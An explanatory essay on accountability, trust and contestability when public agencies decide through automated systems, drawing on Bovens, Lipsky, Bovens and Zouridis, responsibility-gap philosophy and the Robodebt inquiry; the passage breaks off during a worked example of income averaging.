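# Accountability and trust when institutions decide and speak through AI

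## How people hold an institution to account, and where AI enters

Public agencies have used computers for decades to calculate payments and print letters. Agencies and many companies now also use them to decide claims, select people for investigation and answer questions from the public. In a few places, a computer system appears where an official or executive once would have. An *AI intermediary* is any automated system that stands between an institution and a person and decides, advises or speaks for the institution. Even a few lines of code that stop a payment when a form arrives late would count, as would a language model that reads a case file and drafts the reply.

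The procedures for challenging an institution took shape when people made its decisions. A claimant who thinks a decision is wrong expects an official to be able to explain it, and a superior or a judge to be able to overrule that official. Much of the argument about AI in institutions concerns what happens to those expectations when software does some or all of the official's work.

### Accountability

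The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England made property holders give a count of what they held. Now authorities account to citizens instead. Mark Bovens (2007) tells this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* and complains that the term has come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions".

Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, instead proposes a deliberately narrow definition of accountability as a relationship between an *actor*, who owes an explanation of some conduct, and a *forum*, the person or body owed that explanation. First, the actor explains and justifies what happened. The forum then asks questions and can dispute the answers. Finally, the forum reaches a judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes an early case with all three stages, in which elected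 officials in ancient Athens had to justify themselves to a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. A modern forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or, less formally, the press.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the last stage, consequences. Some would call a relationship accountable if the actor merely reports and debates, but Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public bodies and secure redress but often cannot punish anyone. *Designing for Accountable Agents* likewise counts remedy among the outcomes that the public expects, and remedy is usually what matters most to someone who has lost an income.

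Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, responsibility and legal liability. *Transparency* means making information available. This helps a forum, but an agency that publishes its source code has not yet answered any questions. *Responsibility* concerns who did something or was in charge of it, whether or not anyone ever asks. In a large organisation outsiders often cannot work out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can get round it by holding the whole organisation, or the person at the top, to account. Bovens thinks it morally better to judge individuals by their own contributions, but for that the forum has to know what each of them did. *Legal liability* is a duty to compensate or to bear a penalty, and is one possible consequence in one kind of forum. A court can find a public body liable without naming any official at fault. Ministers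 can also lose office over failures for which no court would award damages.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the three stages to AI itself and concludes that people too often cannot question it, discuss anything with it or sanction it. That description is fair, but Bovens defines the actor as an official or an organisation, so the agency that installed the software can answer for it instead. In practice, the agency's staff may be unable to do so, or a forum may be unable to make them.

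### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or body one trusts. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains, either can exist without the other, so a person may have good evidence for trusting someone who then lets them down. Philosophers call such trust justified but not well-grounded.

Most of them also separate trust from reliance. People who rely on an alarm clock are disappointed when it fails, but they may feel betrayed when a friend fails them. It is disputed what trust requires beyond reliance (goodwill, moral commitment and self-interest all have defenders), and some theories add no such requirement and treat trust as a low estimate of risk. On the majority view, it is odd to speak of trusting a scoring formula. A claimant relies on the formula and trusts, or distrusts, the agency that chose to use it.

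The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, argues that trustworthiness should come before trust, because trustworthiness is what people have to judge and trust is only their response. O'Neill says systems of accountability were meant to make that judgement easier. A survey showing more trust in an agency after it adopts AI is therefore good news only if the agency deserves that trust. A fall in trust could mean that people have noticed a real problem.

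### One claim, from letter to remedy

*Contestability* is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. Ruth, an invented claimant in England, has a long-term illness and receives Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions has just reduced her payment. Somebody recorded that she can walk 200 metres, but on most days she manages about 20.

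According to Disability Rights UK's *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations*, Ruth should receive the decision in writing, with reasons and a contact. The government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, advises claimants to understand the reason for a decision before they dispute it. Ruth's letter includes a written statement of reasons, which people on other benefits may have to request. She can also ring the benefits office, where an official will explain the decision and answer questions, which is how she finds out about the 200 metres.

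Next she asks for a *mandatory reconsideration*, an internal review, which she must normally request within one month of the date on the letter (*Challenge and appeal a benefit decision*). Someone looks at her whole claim again, and her award can go down as well as up. The Institute for Fiscal Studies notes in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* that claimants have typically had to go through this stage since 2013, and that it reduces the number of cases that go on to appeal. The reduction alone doesn't show how many people got a correct answer early and how many gave up.

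If the department stands by its decision, Ruth can appeal to an independent tribunal. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that tribunals cleared about 20,000 social security and child support cases at a hearing in April to June 2026, and revised the decision in the claimant's favour in 60% of them. For the type of benefit in Ruth's case, the share was 67%. These figures cover only people who persisted as far as a hearing and presumably thought they had a case, so they are not error rates for benefit decisions in general. The existing appeal route does correct many decisions, but it is slow. The average case was 37 weeks old when it closed, and about 129,000 were still open.

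Suppose Ruth wins, and the department restores her award and pays what it withheld. The decision was contestable, but that doesn't mean anyone was accountable for it. The department may never explain how the wrong distance got into her file. Conversely, a parliamentary committee could question a minister for days about thousands of such mistakes while Ruth's payment stayed cut.

Contesting also differs from what computer scientists call *recourse*. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as concerned with what a person could change to get a better result next time. Contesting looks back at a decision that may have been wrong, which is what Ruth needs, rather than advice on how to qualify next year.

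### Four kinds of AI intermediary

"AI" covers systems that fail in quite different ways. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI systems in government into five classes by what each makes possible for officials and citizens. Merging the two classes of task-specific learned models leaves four.

In a *fixed rule set*, people write the rules and a computer applies them. Several American states run benefits this way, including Florida with ACCESS and Texas with TIERS. Rystrøm and colleagues report that when such systems failed, the cause was typically a rule coded wrongly or a policy whose meaning changed when it was turned into software. Even a correctly coded rule can do harm. In their example, a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of continuous unemployment could exclude women on maternity leave.

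A *predictive score* comes from a model that has learned patterns in past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania rates families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Its formula is a logistic regression, a weighted sum of factors converted into a probability, so auditors can see which factors raise the score. Other scoring models are hard even for experts to inspect. Amazon abandoned one that was trained on ten years of CVs and had learned to mark down applications that mentioned women's colleges.

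A *chatbot* answers in ordinary language and today usually runs on a general-purpose model that an outside company trained. New York City's MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips.

An *agent* carries out several steps by itself, such as reading files, filling in forms and sending replies. Kerry Thornhill reports in Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will "build a case"* (2026) that the US tax agency is piloting one for the later stages of suspected fraud cases. Older machine-learning models flag unusual returns, further checks compare them with other data, and the agent then helps to build the case. A person makes the decision. One taxpayer's case may therefore pass through several kinds of intermediary.

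The opacity of machine learning is only one reason automated decisions are hard to challenge. Most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government runs on fairly simple rules, according to the country's Attorney-General's Department, and Robodebt, the Australian welfare scheme that ended in a royal commission, relied on averaging people's incomes. Even when any programmer could read the rule, a claimant can be unable to get a decision changed if nobody tells her the rule exists or no official may depart from it.

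### The same claim with a machine in between

If software reduces Ruth's award, her letter may look the same, and she may have no way to learn that a machine was involved. In October 2025 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, found that four disclosed their use of automation in the information they must publish about their operations. None had published a policy on it. Some of the other 19 may not automate any decisions. The OAIC did not ask them, and a citizen could not have found out from their websites.

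The reasons change more. An agency that applies a fixed rule can in principle state the exact ground for its decision, but one that uses a score may instead offer a *counterfactual explanation*, which tells the person that the result would have been different if a certain fact about them had been different. Such explanations are easy to produce and understand. Huang and Grote find them a poor tool for spotting errors in data or computation, and point out that they leave the person affected to detect the error. As a partial fix, they propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" queries to the model.

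*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes two ways a decision can be contestable. Its examples come from lending and exam cheating, but the distinction also applies to benefits. In Ruth's case, *y* = 1 if she meets the condition for her award and *y* = 0 if she does not. The agency cannot observe *y* directly, so it uses a model to estimate the probability that *y* = 1 given the recorded facts *x* about her, and pays if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. A decision is *epistemically* contestable if the true probability, given the correct facts, is on the other side of τ from the estimate. It is *normatively* contestable if it gets *y* wrong.

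They argue that standard explanation tools can at most suggest that the model is wrong somewhere near Ruth's case, which is weak ground for reversing the decision about her. Evidence that a recorded fact is false, such as the 200 metres, or that equally well-supported models give different results for her, is better. The strongest evidence lies outside *x* and settles the matter, such as a consultant's report that was not among the model's inputs. Even with a perfect estimate of the probability, an institution would turn away some people who qualify because they resemble people who do not, and only a procedure that admits new evidence can help them.

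When Ruth rings the office, the official may see little more than the result on a screen. If a chatbot answers instead, she will get a fluent explanation, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that such explanations may not reflect the actual basis of a decision. Either way, the questioning stage of accountability gives her little reliable information about how the decision was made.

Internal review depends on who reviews the decision and what they examine, since a reviewer who runs the same program on the same record will get the same answer. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) therefore calls for impartial reviewers with guaranteed access to the record, and warns that organisations can win deference with procedures that change little in practice. Reviewers also cost money. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, as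 K. Sophie Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*. That is one official's view, but it concerns a safeguard that many agencies offer as reassurance.

A tribunal needs someone who is answerable for the decision. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), drafting guidance from Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), says that a law permitting automated decisions must normally name a minister or senior official, by position, and treat the machine's decision as that person's own. But that person has probably never seen Ruth's file and can explain the choice to automate far better than the result in her case. Philosophers speak of a *responsibility gap* when no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Legislation of this kind assigns responsibility but does not fully close that gap.

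Automation could make remedy easier. If a faulty rule cut Ruth's award, correcting it once could put things right for everyone it affected. But the rule could also go uncorrected for years while individuals win their appeals one at a time. In August 2025 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of income support that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA | Automation* presents this as a case where the law had changed and the system had not. The OPC lists a large volume of wrong decisions in a short period among the risks of automation. British social security tribunals received 46,000 new cases in the spring quarter of 2026 and closed 31,000. A coding error that affected a few hundred thousand people would overwhelm them, even if only a minority appealed.

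### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can predict where power and blame will move when software takes over, but not how often. Official inquiries reconstruct who knew what, sometimes with powers to compel documents and testimony, but governments tend to open them after a disaster, so they reveal little about systems that work tolerably well. A dispute over a system still in use shows the pressures on its staff and users before anyone has settled the facts. Appeals and court cases establish concrete errors and legal duties but, like the tribunal figures discussed earlier, leave out people who never complained.

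Studies of human reviewers test whether officials catch a machine's mistakes. To study blame and trust, researchers often use *vignette experiments*, in which people read randomly assigned versions of a short scenario and answer questions about it. Random assignment lets researchers conclude that the AI in the story caused the difference in answers, but not that someone who has really lost a benefit would react the same way. Tests of chatbots and agents measure failures directly, but the testers choose the tasks, and the models may soon be out of date. There are few cases of AI standing in for ministers and executives, and some were partly for publicity.

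All of this evidence generalizes poorly from one kind of intermediary to another. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 prominent papers on AI in government and found that 31% used one type of system to motivate the work but studied another, and that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support.

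## What theories of discretion and responsibility predict

*Discretion* is an official's freedom to choose how a rule applies to a particular case. When software replaces an official, someone still has to make those choices, though perhaps years earlier and elsewhere. Scholars of public administration were studying this shift long before language models existed. Philosophers have asked who deserves the blame when a machine produces a harmful result. Both issues matter to a claimant, because arguing is useful only with someone who can change the decision.

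### Why frontline officials make policy

Most people meet the state through a teacher, a police officer or a caseworker. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) called public employees *street-level bureaucrats* if they deal with citizens directly and have substantial discretion. He argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because their separate decisions add up to what an agency does. If most assessors in an office give claimants the benefit of the doubt about pain, that office has a generous disability policy, even if the minister did not intend one.

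Lipsky thought more detailed rules often fail to solve the problems that discretion creates. Regulations in United States welfare departments were so long and changed so often that staff could consistently follow only the most basic ones and had to choose among the rest. Police officers see far more infractions than they could make arrests for. Some work is too varied to script, and in other work people want officials to notice what is unusual about them. For example, uniform sentences might make courts fairer, but the public also wants judges to consider the circumstances of a crime.

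Lipsky also gives an example in which lawmakers took discretion away from judges and a prosecutor regained some of it. New York State introduced severe mandatory sentences to deter drug dealers. The law also caught addicts on methadone who occasionally sold a dose, who then faced life imprisonment. District Attorney Richard Kuh responded by charging such people with other offences that carried punishments he considered fitting.

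Lipsky thought society was not prepared to abandon decisions about people to machines. He was thinking mainly of teaching, nursing, policing and judging. Agencies that processed large numbers of similar claims had already begun to automate their decisions.

### How judgment moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces that shift in two Dutch agencies. The first awarded student grants. Its officials once had enormous latitude to judge each applicant's talent and need, and sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on. A woman could receive less than a man because she could sew her own clothes. On one occasion the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

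The first computers, in the mid-1960s, only stored records and printed letters. But to automate one step of a process, an agency has to standardise the steps before it. To print letters with fixed wording, for example, it needs a fixed list of possible outcomes and a standard way to reach them. By the early 1980s officials were mostly pressing a button to accept what the computer proposed, although they remained formally responsible for the decision. A 1986 law then set out the assessment in great detail, and clerks who typed in forms replaced the officials who had judged applications. By the time students entered the data themselves, they usually had to lodge a formal objection before a person would look at their case.

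Bovens and Zouridis call the middle stage a *screen-level bureaucracy* and the last a *system-level bureaucracy*.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the computer does | Stores records | Assesses cases and proposes results | Runs the whole process |
| Officials' part in a single case | Full | Partial | None, unless someone objects |
| Staff who matter most | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
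| Room the law leaves to officials | Wide | Little | None |

Their second agency collected traffic fines. Before 1990 a Dutch driver stopped for speeding could explain himself to a police officer, then a prosecutor and finally a judge, any of whom might let him off or reduce the penalty. Under the new system a camera photographed the number plate and a computer issued a fixed fine. Previously, the prosecutor might have lowered the fine if a driver could prove that a road sign had been missing. The new law did not allow for that, and the new agency had no staff to consider it. At first its penalty notices did not carry a telephone number.

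Designers, lawyers and managers now made these choices in advance, for everyone, when they settled what a vague term meant, which data would count and which databases to connect. The student grants software, for instance, contained one reading of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. If software handled the claim of Ruth, the invented claimant whose record wrongly listed her as able to walk 200 metres, a similar choice might decide her case. A designer who gives the form a single box for walking distance has decided, for every claimant, that it doesn't matter how often they can walk that far. The designer will never meet Ruth and may work for a contractor.

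Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, returned to the subject and found that the change had gone much further. In 2014 a computer made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions on its own, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. Computers also settled about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The rules in both systems had become almost impossible to trace because programmers had added to old software for years, and even IT experts could no longer separate the rules for deciding cases from the rest of the program. At the traffic fines agency, a small group of developers worked in a separate building from the main operation and proposed improvements to it. They had no formal authority, since managers had to approve each change, but in practice they steered much of the development.

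The same research describes how agencies now feed one another's decisions into their own, which makes errors harder to contest. In the Netherlands, registering a birth triggers a child benefit application, and the decision on that application goes to another agency, which starts preparing an application for a means-tested supplement. If the first agency later withdraws a wrong decision, the correction may not reach the next agency. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff sometimes could not delete a withdrawn decision from the data and could only attach a note that it was inaccurate. A claimant could win against one agency and still have the old error count against her at the next.

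In a 2019 paper on what they call street-level algorithms, computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein compare how officials and software handle cases that nobody foresaw. An official can consider what the rule is for and adjust her understanding of it before she decides. An algorithm applies the criteria it already has, and its designers can change them only after somebody notices a mistake. The first people with an unfamiliar kind of case therefore suffer the mistakes that prompt a correction. The paper's examples include YouTube's automated decisions about which videos may earn advertising money, automated quality checks on the online labour market Mechanical Turk, and risk scores in bail hearings.

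That argument fits fixed rule sets and predictive scores well, but it fits agents less well, because a language model can read an unusual letter and recognise that the standard rule suits the case badly. This could restore something like discretion at the point of contact. But the agency would still have to decide whether the agent may depart from the rule, and if the supplier replaced the model, its interpretation of the rule could change for every claimant on the same day.

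Researchers still dispute how far technology reduces frontline discretion, and Northcott's (2025) review, *Automating street-level discretion*, starts from the premise that the extent is unclear. Some studies that Zouridis and colleagues discuss found that officials in automated agencies still interpreted and made choices, but less visibly. Officials can, for example, adjust what they type in until the system produces the result they want. De Boer and Raaphorst (2023) analysed data on 549 Dutch inspectors and found that those whose work was more automated felt they had less discretion and enforced rules in a style that was both more legalistic and more accommodating. But their lower sense of discretion did not explain the difference in style, and the study found no evidence that automation curtailed inspectors in the way the theory assumes. This limits the theory but perhaps does not refute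 it, because Bovens and Zouridis confined their claim to large agencies that decide thousands of cases under if-then rules, and inspectors do a different kind of work.

### The case for less discretion

Some people may benefit when computers replace officials' judgment. The woman who received a smaller grant because she could sew, for example, would probably have preferred the computer. *Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018), a review of 44 articles on technology that influences or replaces officials' judgment, suggests that such technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values in public services while weakening professional and relational ones. Roughly, an agency may treat people more equally but know them less well.

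Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019), in *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, use the term *artificial discretion* for AI that supports or replaces an official's judgment. They argue that it should be compared with an unaided official doing the same task. Critics of automation often compare it, at least implicitly, with an official who has plenty of time and no prejudices. Young and colleagues list the ways real officials fall short. Officials make poor predictions about serious matters, such as whether to take a child into care. Their judgment varies from one official to another, and also when an official is tired or upset. Some are prejudiced, and some are corrupt and trade decisions for influence. All are expensive, which matters when an agency has many routine applications to process.

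Lipsky supplies some of the best evidence for this side, although he was defending human services. In 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure to integrate its housing projects racially, tried to stop staff from choosing who lived where by adopting a rule that applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies. The plan did not work. Many employees objected to it, particularly on behalf of the elderly, poor white tenants they had traditionally favoured. Staff told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and staff could help someone by finding the right one. Project managers failed to report empty flats, or showed unwelcome applicants only the unattractive ones.

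Lipsky attributed at least part of this bias to the job rather than to officials' bad character. Officials with too many cases need quick ways to sort people, and they draw on the stereotypes of the society around them. He therefore expected that if an agency suppressed one bias without changing the workload, others would soon appear. His explanation supports automation more strongly than blaming a few bigots would, because better recruitment cannot solve a problem that comes from the job.

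He also thought it nearly impossible to hold street-level bureaucrats to account for the quality of their work. Their superiors would need to know what they want, measure whether they get it, compare one worker with another and have rewards or penalties strong enough to matter. In most of these jobs they can't, because officials decide in private and write the records that a supervisor would later check. Economists would call this a principal-agent problem. Attempts at control can also make the service worse. Under President Nixon, the federal government audited welfare offices for mistakes in accepting applicants but not for mistakes in refusing them, so welfare workers could improve their figures by turning people away.

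An auditor can test one program more easily than the private reasoning of a thousand caseworkers. Elected politicians also gain more control over how their laws are applied. Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their decision trees and forms online, so that citizens could check a result and challenge the designers' reading of the law. They also proposed that parliaments review how agencies translate legislation into software. But none of this happens automatically. The almost untraceable rules that Zouridis and colleagues later found in the child benefit and tax systems would have been hard to publish in any useful form.

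The best answer to the case for less discretion is that a program can be arbitrary too. Bovens and Zouridis argue that an overly rigid system is arbitrary when it treats two people identically even though their circumstances differ in ways any sensible person would consider. They suggest hardship clauses that let officials depart from a rule when its result is plainly unjust, and a guarantee that a member of staff will look at an individual's situation on request. They also accept that large welfare states can no longer fully account for every decision. That may be tolerable for a parliament, but Ruth needs an explanation of the decision in her own case.

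Young and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that agencies automate tasks that need little discretion and use AI to support officials where tasks are less structured or outcomes harder to define. They admit that nobody knows at what level of discretion the machine stops being the better choice. Sorting by task is also a problem because the same task can be simple for most people and hard for a few. The Dutch child benefit agency dealt with this by sending cases it could not easily automate, such as those involving a child born abroad, to a civil servant. That works when the designers know in advance what a hard case looks like, but a claimant whose hard case the system classifies as easy will never reach the civil servant.

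Another problem with keeping a person involved in harder cases is that the person may rely too heavily on the software, a tendency now called automation bias. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson on software that helped officials apply the law. The legal quality of decisions was much better when the software supported the official fully. Most errors occurred where it covered only part of the decision, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that the screen-level agency, where a person and a machine share the decision, may be the worst of their three arrangements, though many governments now present it as the safe one.

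### Five arguments about responsibility

The usual reply to arguments that AI makes responsibility disappear is that the organisation using the AI remains answerable for what the AI does, much as a hospital answers for its staff. This reply is stronger against some of the arguments than others.

The oldest argument is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980. To blame someone personally for an outcome, one normally has to show that the person helped to cause it and did not act under compulsion or in excusable ignorance. That is hard when many officials each did a little and knew only a part. Thompson, like Bovens, still preferred to judge individuals by what they did, including any failure to supervise. He objected to automatically blaming whoever sits at the top, or the organisation as a whole. Automation involves more people and organisations,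 including the programmer, the supplier of the data and the company that trained the model.

The reply addresses the problem of many hands well when someone needs a remedy, as Ruth's appeal showed. It is less useful for preventing errors, because an agency that pays compensation without finding out which choice caused an error is likely to repeat it.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias went further in 2004. He argued, roughly, that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know and control how it will behave. On his account, a machine that learns changes its own behaviour in response to data, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do in a given case. When such a machine causes harm, it leaves what he called a responsibility gap. He thought society would have to choose between giving up such machines and living with the gap.

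Matthias's argument cannot excuse an agency that uses a fixed rule set, since people wrote every rule. The argument is also easy to overstate for learning systems. An agency may be unable to predict which claimants a predictive score will misjudge and still know that it will misjudge some. It can measure how often this happens, decide whether that rate is acceptable and give people a quick way to complain. If it does none of these things, it is to blame for deploying the system carelessly. The argument still applies, more narrowly, when an agency tests a system properly, accepts a low error rate and provides a good appeal. Someone will still suffer a wrong decision that no person chose or could have foreseen for her in particular. The agency can owe her a remedy even though none of its staff did anything wrong.

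Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, was more worried that the wrong person would be blamed. In her 2019 account, a human operator can become a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. She drew on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Public accounts of both focused on the errors of operators and pilots who were struggling with confusing automated systems. A caseworker who has four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in a similar position.

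Elish could grant that the organisation is answerable in law and still expect it to tell the public, and perhaps the court, that an employee failed to follow procedure. An organisation under scrutiny has an obvious interest in that explanation. The standard reply therefore does not answer Elish's argument. Evidence is needed to establish whether the blame really falls on the nearest employee.

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a *retribution gap*. People who suffer a wrong often want whoever deserves it to be punished, as well as wanting money. A robot cannot deserve punishment, and the people who built or used it may not have done anything bad enough to deserve it either. Danaher worried that, with no proper target for this desire, the public would find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. He also thought some good might come of the gap, because societies might rethink how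 much they value retribution. An organisation can partly close the gap by paying damages and dismissing its director, but whether that satisfies anyone is a psychological question. The question hardly arises for an ordinary benefit error, because most claimants want their money and perhaps an apology, but it becomes pressing when an automated scheme has ruined people.

The economist and writer Dan Davies makes the strongest argument against the standard reply in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). In his view, a person can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that she could change it. In large organisations, a policy routinely determines the outcome, the employee who delivers the news can't change it, and the people who wrote the policy never hear from anyone it hurts. Davies calls this an *accountability sink*. A familiar example is airline staff turning a passenger away under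 company rules. Accountability sinks can arise without a conspiracy or AI, because any organisation that makes thousands of decisions has to rely on standard policies. Its managers may also come to appreciate the protection this gives them.

The Dutch fines agency without a telephone number fits this description closely. It was formally answerable, and a driver could appeal to the public prosecutor, but the agency itself had no ordinary way to learn that something was wrong. In such a case the organisation remains answerable, but this gives little help because no part of it both receives the complaint and has the power to act on it. The agency would have to connect those two functions itself, or someone outside would have to force it to.

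### A framework that keeps people responsible

Schmitz and Bryson (2025) give the fullest version of the reply in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use the term *ethics sink* for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they mistakenly treat something else, such as an AI system, as responsible. They argue that these sinks come from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution around it, that using AI never makes them inevitable, and that an institution that permits them is negligent.

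Schmitz and Bryson start with how a bureaucracy controls its own staff. Officials give up some freedom to act on their personal convictions, and in return they carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This bargain holds because officials care about promotion, income and liberty, so rewards and penalties can influence them. An AI system can't be controlled this way. Its operators can make it respond to incentives and later remove that response, they can erase its memory of any penalty, and switching it off is maintenance rather than a penalty. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that responsibility must always rest with people, even when a system seems human or acts with some independence.

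Schmitz and Bryson argue that officials can be held responsible for an AI system's output without knowing how the system works inside, as long as they can check whether the output is right. This is their answer to the objection that modern AI is notoriously hard to understand, and that it would be unfair to hold people responsible for something they cannot understand. Managers are similarly responsible for their employees' work, although they cannot see into their employees' brains. If a program marks the points on which two documents disagree, for example, an official can read both documents and see whether it has marked the right ones.

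They derive three requirements from this. An agency should keep clear and just lines of human accountability for every decision that AI affects. It should make sure people can verify that the system works correctly. And it should introduce AI only where it harms neither the faithful execution of the law nor what they call *stewardship*, the long-term stability that a civil service provides.

Under the first requirement, a person can properly bear responsibility only if she has both something to lose and room to decide. Schmitz and Bryson point out that the employee in Elish's crumple zone lacks the second. By that standard, a law that treats a machine's decision as a senior official's own, like the Australian provisions described earlier, meets only part of the requirement. The official must also have been able to choose, limit or stop the system.

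Schmitz and Bryson maintain that verification is always possible in a bureaucracy, because people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. This is convincing for comparing documents, but much less convincing for a score that predicts whether a child will come to harm. Nobody can check that prediction on the day, and if the agency removes the child from home, nobody will ever learn what would have happened otherwise. People can verify only how often such scores are right across many families. Schmitz and Bryson's framework allows for this, since it requires only verification within a stated range of certainty. But it means that the people who tested and bought the model can fairly answer for a score's accuracy, while the caseworker who sees only that score can't. Checking every output would also take up much of the labour that the system was supposed to save.

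Stewardship raises a deeper disagreement with the case for less discretion. Schmitz and Bryson, drawing on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, value the variety of moral outlooks among officials because strict and lenient officials correct each other over time, and some will question or report an improper order. Young and colleagues would record much of that variety as inconsistency. Both descriptions can be accurate. A claimant who is assigned a strict official loses out, but the public may be safer if a government with bad intentions has to persuade thousands of people instead of changing one program. Experiments can't settle how much unequal treatment is worth accepting for that protection, because that is a question of values.

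The framework describes what agencies ought to do and offers no evidence that they do it. Combined with the older theories, however, it leads to testable claims.

### Five predictions

1. When an automated scheme goes badly wrong, investigators should be able to trace most of the harm to a few general choices about definitions, data or purchasing, which people made before anyone opened a claimant's file. If thousands of separate misjudgments by staff did the damage instead, the theory of Bovens and Zouridis fails for that scheme.

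2. Compared with unaided officials, automated systems should treat similar people more alike and make worse mistakes about unusual ones. Those mistakes should do most harm where no official has an *override*, the power to replace the system's result with their own decision. If officials who have an override mostly use it to make decisions less accurate or more prejudiced, the case for less discretion gains ground.

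3. Officials who review a machine's results should often approve wrong ones, especially if they are short of time or see only the information that the machine used. Reviewers who reliably catch errors would show that sharing a decision between a person and a machine is safer than the early Dutch research suggested.

4. When a machine causes harm, the theories disagree about where blame will go. Matthias and Danaher give reason to expect that some of it will find no satisfactory target. Elish's account points to the nearest employee, and the reply that organisations remain answerable implies that people will blame the agency and its leaders. Experiments that ask people to divide up the blame can compare these possibilities.

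5. A named minister or a friendly point of contact should do little for claimants unless somebody they can reach has the power to change the result. If Davies is right, a call handler without that power should leave people about as frustrated as a chatbot without it. Should people clearly prefer the powerless human, they must value something in the contact besides the chance of a different decision.

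## Official inquiries into automated welfare systems

People who lose money to a faulty automated scheme can often tell that the decision about them is wrong, but they can't see the legal advice, the internal emails or the instructions the programmers worked from. A royal commission, a parliamentary committee or an ombudsman can demand those documents. Their inquiries are therefore a good way to test the prediction that a few general choices cause most of the harm.

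The fullest record concerns Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses before it reported in July 2023. Even so, it had so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct much of events from emails and briefings.

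### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the income recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. The Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how Robodebt eliminated most of this work.

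Under the new scheme, the department's software found the mismatch and the department told the recipient to explain it online. If she did not explain it, or simply agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, which was often a whole year. It then recalculated her benefit as if she had earned the average every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns 1,000 dollars a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and then spends 13 fortnights on benefit earning nothing. The tax office has a record of 13,000 dollars for the year, an average of 500 dollars a fortnight. In a simplified version of the benefit rules, the department ignores the first 100 dollars of fortnightly income and deducts half of the rest from her benefit, which is 0.5 × (*y* − 100) for any income *y* above 100 dollars.

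While she was on benefit, her real income was zero, so the correct deduction was zero and the department had paid her the right amount. With an averaged income of 500 dollars a fortnight, the deduction was 0.5 × (500 − 100) = 200 dollars. Over 13 fortnights, this produced a debt of 2,600 dollars, none of which she owed. The scheme could add a 10% penalty of 260 dollars.

The error does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits in those months, so there is no payment to increase.

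We can compare her with a man who earned 500 dollars every fortnight of the year, claimed benefit for the last 13 fortnights and declared none of his earnings.

| | Woman who lost her job | Man who hid his earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in fortnights 1–13 | $1,000 each | $500 each |
| Earnings in fortnights 14–26, on benefit | $0 | $500 each |
| Annual total at the tax office | $13,000 | $13,000 |
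| Real overpayment | $0 | $2,600 |
| Debt according to averaging | $2,600 | $2,600 |

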